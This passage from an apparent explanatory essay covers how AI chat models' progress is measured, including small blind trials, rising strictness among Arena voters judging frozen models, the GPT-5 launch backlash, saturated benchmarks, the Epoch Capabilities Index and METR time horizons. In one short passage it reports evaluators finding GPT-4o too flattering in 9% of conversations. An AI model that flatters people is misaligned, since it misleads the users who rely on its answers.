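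The poll is only weak evidence against these figures. A model that wins on 57% of prompts would still win on at most one of five in about 11% of such polls. Karpathy also chose only amusing prompts, whereas OpenAI's best result came from professional queries. The two comparisons may also have used different older models, since Karpathy called his GPT-4 and OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o.

A third comparison used answers that people could check. The software company Box had models extract 17,000 items of information from more than 500 legal contracts. Its chief executive, whose remarks Kowatek also reprints, said that GPT-4.5's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Box was about to offer GPT-4.5 to its customers, so it wasn't a neutral tester. But if the figure is roughly right, there was a large improvement that no one could have detected from five jokes.

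Karpathy had lost confidence in informal tests by then. He worried about small samples and about people seeing what they expected to see, and said, "I don't really know how good these models are right now."

### A trial that one person can run

The office manager can learn much more from about 60 well-chosen comparisons than from eleven everyday ones. At five minutes each they take five hours in total, or about ten minutes a day for a month. She could proceed like this:

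1. She collects 60 requests from her own work that are hard but have answers she can check, such as a spreadsheet formula she can run or a question about a contract she knows well.
2. Before seeing any answers, she writes down what a good answer to each request must get right.
3. She gives each request to both models in a new chat with memory switched off. A colleague removes the models' names and tosses a coin to decide which answer she reads first.
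4. She checks both answers against her notes and then picks the better one or calls a tie.
5. She adds up the results only after the last request, so that she isn't tempted to stop when her favourite is ahead.

Testing only on requests that the old model has already got wrong favours the new model. Some of those failures were bad luck, so even the old model would do better on a second attempt. Having both models answer afresh removes this advantage, but the selection would still over-represent the old model's lasting weaknesses. The trial would then show whether the new model fixes the old problems but could miss any new ones it brings.

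If half of the 60 comparisons are ties, 30 are decisive. The table shows how many of those a model must win to meet the 5% standard, and how likely the new model is to do so.

| Decisive comparisons | Wins needed | Chance of success if its true win rate is 80% | Chance of success if its true win rate is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 38% | 9% |
| 15 | 12 | 65% | 17% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 25% |
| 30 | 21 | 94% | 36% |

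The trial will usually detect a large advantage but often miss a moderate one. If the new model wins 17 of the 30, its win rate is 57%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 73%, so the result doesn't settle which model is better. If the new model costs more, she might reasonably keep the old one, but she has no grounds for telling her colleagues that the two are equally good.

She may not know which kinds of request will show a difference between the models. Lee shows that when the difference lies mostly in a few kinds, a tester can reach a result with fewer judgments by first trying a few requests of every kind and then focusing on the kinds where the models differ most. For example, she might find in a first round that the models differ on spreadsheets but not on letters. She should then collect new spreadsheet requests and count only the new ones, because some of the first-round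 differences will have been luck. This method saves no judgments if the difference is spread evenly over all kinds of request.

She should also try about 20 everyday requests, in case the new model has become worse at something simple. If it now fails at one everyday request in ten, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure.

She could cast blind votes on ready-made answers at a website like the one described in VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. The site showed visitors pairs of unlabelled answers to the same prompt and told them at the end which model they had preferred. The results visitors posted were split. Such a site hides the models' names for her, but its prompts may have little to do with her work.

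The office manager could also save time by having a third model judge the answers. But *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes systematic differences between model judges and people. Model judges may, for example, prefer longer answers or be influenced by the order in which they read them. The paper's statistical correction brings a model's ratings closer to people's using only a small set of human judgments. She could at least judge some of the pairs herself and see how often the model agrees with her.

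None of this tests longer conversations. To test those, she could take ten tasks and give both models the same details in the same order, one message at a time. Ten conversations can reveal only a very large difference, so she might then use both models at work for a month, tossing a coin before each task to choose one. She would record whether the model finished each task and how often she had to correct it. Her expectations could influence her notes because she would know which model she was using, but she would be less likely to misjudge whether an invoice added up than which of two replies sounded better.

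## How users' standards change while models stay the same

Suppose an office manager subscribes to a chatbot and a year later finds its answers worse than she remembered. The company may have changed the model without telling her. Or her standards may have risen because she has seen better answers elsewhere or now notices mistakes she used to overlook. Her complaint would be the same either way, so to tell the two apart, a tester would have to show people answers from an unchanged model over a long period, without telling them which model it is.

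### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Arena collected such data without planning to. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed its public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Many models in the log were frozen, meaning that they do not change after release. Some were dated versions that a developer had promised to keep fixed, and others were models that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues excluded product names that can point to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

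They looked at how often voters chose "both are bad". The overall share would be misleading, because Arena keeps replacing weak models with stronger ones. They therefore compared each pair with itself, using the formula

chance of "both are bad" = α + β × months since May 2023,

where every pair has its own α and all pairs share the same β. Two weak models get a high α and two strong ones a low α, so β reflects only how verdicts on the same pair change. It came out at 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%.

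The raw votes also show the increase. Voters judged fourteen of the pairs at least 50 times in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. They rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen pairs, and the overall share of these rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If each pair had been equally likely to go up or down, all fourteen would go up about once in 16,000 times, although some pairs share a model, so they aren't fully independent.

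The speed of the increase is less certain than its direction. Separate estimates for each month show a rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. The estimate from pairs that people judged over at least six months is 1.10 points a month.

### Why a moving threshold barely affects the ranking

Chen and colleagues describe a verdict with a simple model. A voter rejects both answers if

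max(q_A, q_B) < r,

where q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 70 points out of 100 and the other 60. If her threshold is 50, she votes for the first answer. If it has risen to 75, she votes "both are bad", although she still thinks the first answer is 10 points better. Rejecting both is an absolute verdict, which depends on a standard she has in mind. Choosing between them is a relative verdict, for which she needs only the two answers in front of her.

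The votes followed this pattern. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters picked an answer, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 that share stayed about the same, plausibly changing by at most 1.9 points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023 the stronger model's share was less steady, falling by up to 9.4 points in the early months, when Arena had few votes and few models.

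A rising threshold doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose that, leaving out ties, 15 of 100 votes reject both answers, 57 favour the stronger model and 28 favour the weaker one. The stronger model then has 67% of the decisive votes. If voters become stricter and eight of those votes turn into "both are bad", the stronger model's new share depends on which eight change. It is about 68% if five had favoured the stronger model and three the weaker, but 74% if all eight had favoured the weaker. The stable share in 2024 is therefore an empirical finding, and it agrees with older psychological research, in which people compared two things side by side more consistently than they rated them one at a time.

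Stricter voters can still make models look more alike. The study's ratings, like RSI Arena's, count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, the stronger model's lead falls from 77 rating points to 68, even though voters who pick a winner still prefer it as often as before.

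### What else could have changed

Voters might have asked harder questions, companies might have changed the settings of the models they run, Arena might have changed its website, or different people might have started voting. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by repeating the calculation on votes that it should affect less.

| Possible explanation | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
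|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | All, adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 |
| Changed settings | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changed settings | Models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Changed website | Within periods between major changes | 2.61 |
| Changed website | Within periods between any changes | 1.03 |
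| Different voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The evidence on prompts is indirect because the log doesn't contain their text. The adjustment relies instead on a language model's labels for features such as complexity and need for specialist knowledge, and two prompts with the same labels can still differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues also looked at prompts that many people repeat and found a rise of 1.61 points, but they had too few votes on these prompts to rule out chance.

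Even a frozen model can answer differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Such changes would usually affect how much the model writes, so the researchers checked 40 models for trends in answer length. Only eight passed their strict test of stability. The rise was smaller for pairs of these eight models than for all pairs, but it did not disappear, so changed settings may explain part of the overall rise.

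Changes to the website explain little. Its code changed 56 times in the period, but the share of "both are bad" jumped no more at the eleven largest changes than at ordinary dates chosen for comparison.

The increase in harsh verdicts also appeared among 24,508 voters whose recorded votes spanned at least a month, so it probably isn't only the result of sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. New voters also seem to have arrived with higher standards over time. On the same pair of models, a voter's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023.

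These results are weaker than they seem, because the log identifies voters by network address. Several people in an office may share an address, and one person who changes networks looks like a new voter. A returning voter may also ask a harder question the second time, even if Arena draws the same two models.

If the voters did change, we can't tell from the log how. They may have raised their threshold r, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws, which lowers the quality they see. We also can't tell whether better models caused the change. Voters did not judge more harshly after seeing a strong model in their previous comparison, so any effect of better models must build up slowly. But the average quality of models on Arena rose almost steadily over time, and many other things that affect voters may have changed steadily too, so their effects are hard to separate.

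### Correcting for the change with frozen models

A developer can use frozen models as a reference even without knowing why verdicts have changed. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of comparisons that include the developer's model in January, and in 22% in July. Over the same period, the share for pairs of frozen models rises from 17% to 23%. Six of the seven points then reflect a change that affects all models, and only one might come from the developer's model.

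Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 frozen models with many votes. Seventeen appeared to be getting worse, and "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, the researchers then estimated the shared monthly change from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a clear rise and one a clear fall, so the correction works better on average than for individual models.

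The correction would also remove an increase in prompt difficulty shared across models, so its success doesn't prove that voters became stricter. Showing people the same saved prompts and answers each month would be a better test, because it would keep prompt difficulty constant. A developer should also keep the uncorrected figure, because if users now need more from a chatbot, their dissatisfaction is real even when the model is unchanged.

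Rising standards can hide much progress. By the study's ratings, a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who followed only the rejection rate would have thought that chat had not improved. The log ends a year before Altman called chat saturated, so it is unknown whether standards kept rising until then.

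Opinion outside Arena is harder to interpret, because people know which product they are discussing and the products keep changing. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, 2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums and had a language model classify the tone of those that mentioned a single model. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%. The negative share for Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, with the largest improvement around the release of Claude 4, when Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code became widely available. Rising standards could explain the trend for OpenAI. If standards rose for every company's models, a product can evidently still improve fast enough, or become useful for enough new tasks, to please people more.

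### When the product did change

Users began complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse soon after its release. In July 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4 had become much worse between March and June at some tasks, including identifying prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), all 500 numbers in that test were prime. Both versions were guessing, but the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the score collapsed. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared.

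AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. The article found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but its behaviour had changed, and users might need different prompts to get the same results. For someone whose usual prompt has stopped working, the product is worse even if the model's capability is unchanged. James Zou, one of the researchers behind the original test, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

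OpenAI denied that it had made GPT-4 "dumber". In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, it suggested that people notice more problems when they use a model more heavily. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off. The Arena votes offer some support for these explanations, since voters with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers 2.56 percentage points more often than less experienced voters in the same month. But people who vote that many times may have been stricter from the start.

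A complaint can also be right about a model that hasn't changed. In December 2023, users said that GPT-4 had become lazy and was giving incomplete answers, especially in programming (The Decoder, *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*). OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November, but added that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that such faults could take a long time to notice (Search Engine Roundtable). In February 2024, Altman wrote that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

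The clearest admission of a decline is Sam Altman's, about the writing of GPT-5.2. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes weeks of complaints that the model's prose was harder to read and less fluid than earlier models'. At a developer event in January 2026, Altman said, "I think we just screwed that up." He explained that OpenAI had limited capacity and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", as quoted by Wilkins in Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops*. Wilkins also cites a reviewer who found a flatter tone, worse translations and contradictions in answers about long documents.

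Altman gave no measurements, so the size of the decline is unknown. But a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so rising standards alone probably don't explain these complaints. GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models at other tasks, so a programmer and a novelist could reasonably disagree about whether ChatGPT had improved.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was much better on technical tests. VentureBeat reported that it solved 74.9% of a set of programming problems, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o. But many users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back.

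Their first impressions were partly shaped by a technical fault. ChatGPT now chose automatically between several versions of GPT-5, and on launch day this system failed for hours. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", and he promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. The researcher Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) also quoted, complained that even when the system worked, someone who asked "GPT-5" might get one of the best models available or one of the worst. By 15 August GPT-4o was back for all paying users and OpenAI had promised a warmer GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts*. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman later admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the launch.

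*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August under the protest's hashtag, #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all posting under a protest hashtag, so they show why some users were angry but not how many people preferred GPT-4o.

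A larger analysis of the movement, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), assigned about a fifth of the posts to two themes, collective action and user rights. People who write such posts may be objecting to how OpenAI treated them, whatever they think of GPT-5's answers. On Reddit, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points around the launch, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints about removed features and declining performance rose together. Sentiment partly recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

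Blind comparisons from the time show a much smaller difference than the protest suggests. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 personal conversations, for example to vent or ask for life advice. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest ties. Surge AI calls this a "clear preference", but GPT-4o won only 52.7% of the roughly 770 decisive comparisons. Its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 56%, and by Lee's formula, reliably detecting such a small difference would take about 3,500 decisive comparisons.

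The evaluators marked GPT-4o as too flattering in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%, but they also found GPT-4o less robotic. Some wanted comfort and others practical advice, so an almost even vote can hide strong preferences in both directions.

On the blind-voting site that VentureBeat described, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, but those who posted may not be typical of all voters. The site's creator told both models to write short answers without formatting so that voters couldn't easily recognise them. That made the test fairer but removed part of the style that GPT-4o's admirers missed. Both this site and Surge AI used a chat version of GPT-5, which the site's creator said did no extended reasoning, so neither comparison was a good test of GPT-5's gains on difficult problems.

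Users protested again in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two newer, smaller models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give unsafe advice.

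Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. Their test can't establish that, because it did not include the full GPT-5 and no users rated the replies. All three models also had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a warmer model to score higher.

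## How to tell whether progress has stalled or the test has reached its limit

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini got almost the same empathy scores, which could have four explanations. The task may be solved, meaning nobody could write a better reply. The test may be saturated, meaning the models would differ only on harder items. The judges may be unable to tell which reply is better. Or the models may have stalled, meaning better replies are possible but the newer model doesn't write them.

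### What each explanation predicts

A tester can narrow down the explanation by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Explanation | Harder items | Expert judges | Longer tasks | Old and new versions side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is solved | Users want nothing harder of this kind | Cannot improve on either answer | Both versions finish the job | Ties, however many people judge |
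| The test is saturated | New version pulls ahead | See a difference only on the harder items | New version finishes more of them | Ties on the old items, wins for the new version on harder ones |
| The judges cannot tell | Votes stay even unless someone checks the answers | Prefer the new version | New version finishes more, if someone can check the result | Even split among ordinary judges, wins for the new version among experts |
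| The models have stalled | Both versions fail equally often | Find equally serious faults in both | Both versions fail at the same length | Even split, even among experts |

Answers can tie because the task is solved or because the model has stalled, so the tester should also ask an expert to write a better answer. If nobody can improve much on the model's answer, as with "six minutes" for a soft-boiled egg, the task is probably solved. In May 2025, people could solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that no model could, so models still had plenty of room to improve on that test.

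The harder items should be ones that the old version sometimes gets right. They must not be so hard that both versions fail them all.

Suppose a tax office replaces its chatbot, and callers vote for the old and new versions equally often. Both are right about 98% of routine questions, such as when a return is due. A tester then collects 200 questions from people who moved abroad during the year, and a tax adviser checks every answer. If the old version gets 40% right and the new one 70%, the routine questions were saturated. If callers' votes are still evenly split on these 200 questions despite that gap, callers also can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If both versions get 40% right and the adviser can answer the questions they missed, the models have stalled on questions of this kind, although a tie on 200 questions is compatible with a true difference of nearly 10 points. In either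 case, if callers hardly ever ask such questions, the task is close to solved for them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

When testers keep switching to harder benchmarks, last year's model and this year's may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compare such models. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined index on which GPT-5.1 fell from first place to 70th within a year.

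The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program then looks for the values of C, D and α that come closest to all the known scores at once.

A small example with α = 1 shows how models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test. An old model scores 50% on an easy test of difficulty 0, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. Because the middle model took both tests, we can tell that the new model is four units ahead of the old one.

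Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the tests. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

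Progress also seems to have sped up. The best-fitting line rises by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is only moderate evidence, because the method also found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The measured increase, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, in points. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it put the rate of increase at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score has risen by 22 points in the year or so since GPT-5.1 led the index, which is faster than the trend, though comparing just two models gives only a rough estimate.

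The index can keep rising only while it includes benchmarks on which the best models still fail. Faulty questions in its benchmarks also affect it, and it gives each model a single number, even though models from different developers have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test with images.

The index is a poor guide to chat quality because its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4.5, which many people enjoyed talking to, scored 2.09, slightly less than the small reasoning model o1-mini. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap equal to about a year and a half of average progress, yet Surge AI's evaluators were almost evenly split between the two in personal conversations. Part of this contrast arises because the evaluators talked to a chat version of GPT-5, while the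 index used its strongest reasoning setting.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR uses human working time as its scale, which has no fixed top because a task can always be longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

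chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the model succeeds on 81% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 19% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then about 1.1 hours.

Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

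The horizon also depends a lot on the kind of task. METR (2026) notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR's main set of tasks contains no ordinary conversation, so a long horizon is no evidence that a model is good company or gives tactful advice.

### How fast horizons have doubled

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and calculated the doubling times again.

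| Period | Doubling time, old set (days) | Doubling time, new set (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth was faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but the choice of set alone changed the figure for growth since 2023 by about a fifth. METR kept its earlier estimates for the oldest models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar rate. Ho and colleagues use a formula to convert the index's units into time horizons, and by that formula the growth since April 2024 would double the horizon about every 100 days. The rates agree partly because they fitted the formula to METR's own results.

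A constant doubling time may not mean that models are improving at a constant rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so some of the rapid growth of 2024 may have come from crossing this easier range. That can't explain the growth since then, because the best models were already past it.

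The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

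Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026, with their plausible ranges.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

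From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Someone who needs reliable results would therefore have noticed less progress than the headline figure indicates, though the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that both horizons may have grown at the same rate.

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to find the limit of the model's ability. The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because, as Understanding AI explains, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of that limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the others.

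A simplified calculation shows how much the horizon can then depend on a few tasks. Suppose all 31 long tasks take people the same time T, and β is 0.6, roughly the value implied by the two horizons of Opus 4.6. A model that solves 16 of the 31 has a horizon of 1.1 × T, and one that solves 19 has a horizon of 2.2 × T. Solving three more tasks doubles the horizon, which would take three months on the trend since 2024. METR's real calculation also uses the shorter tasks, but they add little information about the horizon when a model solves nearly all of them.

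Errors in the human times make this worse. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction was possible. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

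METR's set of tasks had saturated, even though the scale has no upper limit. The same is happening to a set of tasks that measures time horizons for answers without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solves almost all of those tasks, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon anywhere between 8 minutes and an hour.

Harder test items can show whether progress has stalled or the test has reached its limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did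 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A saturated test had hidden both this weakness in judgment and the continued progress on tasks with a checkable result.

### A summarisation score that stopped ranking models

Scores from model judges can bunch together near the top. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Preserving What Matters*, from their work choosing a model to write summaries at the software company ServiceNow. Eight models summarised 445 contracts, and a model judge graded the summaries from 0 to 1. The best and worst models differed by 0.002 on whether a summary had invented anything, 0.025 on how understandable it was, and 0.057 on how faithful it was to the contract.

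Fahimi and colleagues replaced the overall grade with a list of items. A language model reads the source text once and lists its facts, marking each as a main point or a supporting detail. It then checks every summary against the same list. One of the resulting scores is

fact preservation = (main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts).

For example, a page about camera settings contained four main facts and three supporting ones. A small ServiceNow model's summary kept two main facts and one supporting fact, so it scored 2/4 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.33. GPT-4o's summary kept three main facts and two supporting ones, so it scored 3/4 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.25. GPT-4o scored lower despite being more complete because the formula penalises supporting facts. That suits a news digest but could be dangerous for a contract, where a supporting detail may be the one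 that costs money. A second score measures how many attributes of people, products and other entities a summary keeps. GPT-4o scored 0.67 on this measure and the ServiceNow model scored 0.44.

The itemised scores spread the eight models much further apart on the contracts, by 0.32 to 0.48. But a wider spread doesn't by itself mean that the scores distinguish the models better, because stretching a scale also stretches its chance variation. The old judge's completeness scores ranged only from 0.71 to 0.89, yet they put the eight models in the same order as the fact preservation scores, except for two models that tied on fact preservation. The old completeness grades therefore still ranked the models, although the grades for invention and clarity no longer did.

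Fahimi and colleagues say the next step is to test whether people prefer the summaries with higher itemised scores. Without that test, we can't tell whether the old judge missed real differences in quality or the new score magnifies unimportant ones.

They also found that harder items can mislead a weak judge. When the models had to compress several documents into 100 words, the judge's grades for avoiding invented details fell from almost 10 out of 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. The summaries had left out details to meet the limit, and the judge mistook the omissions for inventions. A tester who makes a task harder therefore has to check that the judge can still grade it accurately.

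### Why gains on tests may not reach users

A test can measure real progress that makes little difference to the people who use the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*).

A bottleneck could explain the gap between activity and releases. If writing code makes up 36% of the work on a release, and programmers do that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the total time falls to

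0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. A better model would then help little until people also got faster at deciding what to build and checking that it works. The missing rise in downloads is harder to interpret, because people may simply have downloaded better programs.

OpenAI's figures on its own research show how agents perform on real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, took the first series, which covered January to July 2026, as a sign that progress on these tasks was flat. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described the same period more favourably. It reported that success rates had generally risen, but that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

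The newer figures appear to be still rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a success rate of about 25% to 35% had at least doubled in seven months. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI made these estimates itself, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved.

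In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates of this "80% horizon" based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates predicted.

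Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that someone familiar with the work can be up to ten times as fast, but even that would not close a 33-fold gap. Real tasks are also often vague, and no program can check the result. Naam's figures and OpenAI's can both be right, because agents can get much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach an 80% success rate.

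Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, whereas people who extended METR's trend to everyday research expected too much of models. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded from recent scores that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning were also surprised. Their median forecast had been that models might pass a 7-minute horizon by 2028, but Astra probably reached at least 15 minutes in 2026.

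### What the following year showed about the plateau claims

Models in general did not stall in August 2025, since newer ones have outperformed GPT-5 on harder items and longer tasks. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to nearly 96%, and the Epoch index rose by 22 points in the year after GPT-5.1. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours) and that of Opus 4.6, released half a year later, at about 12 hours. Even the bottom of the plausible range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is higher than the estimate for GPT-5.

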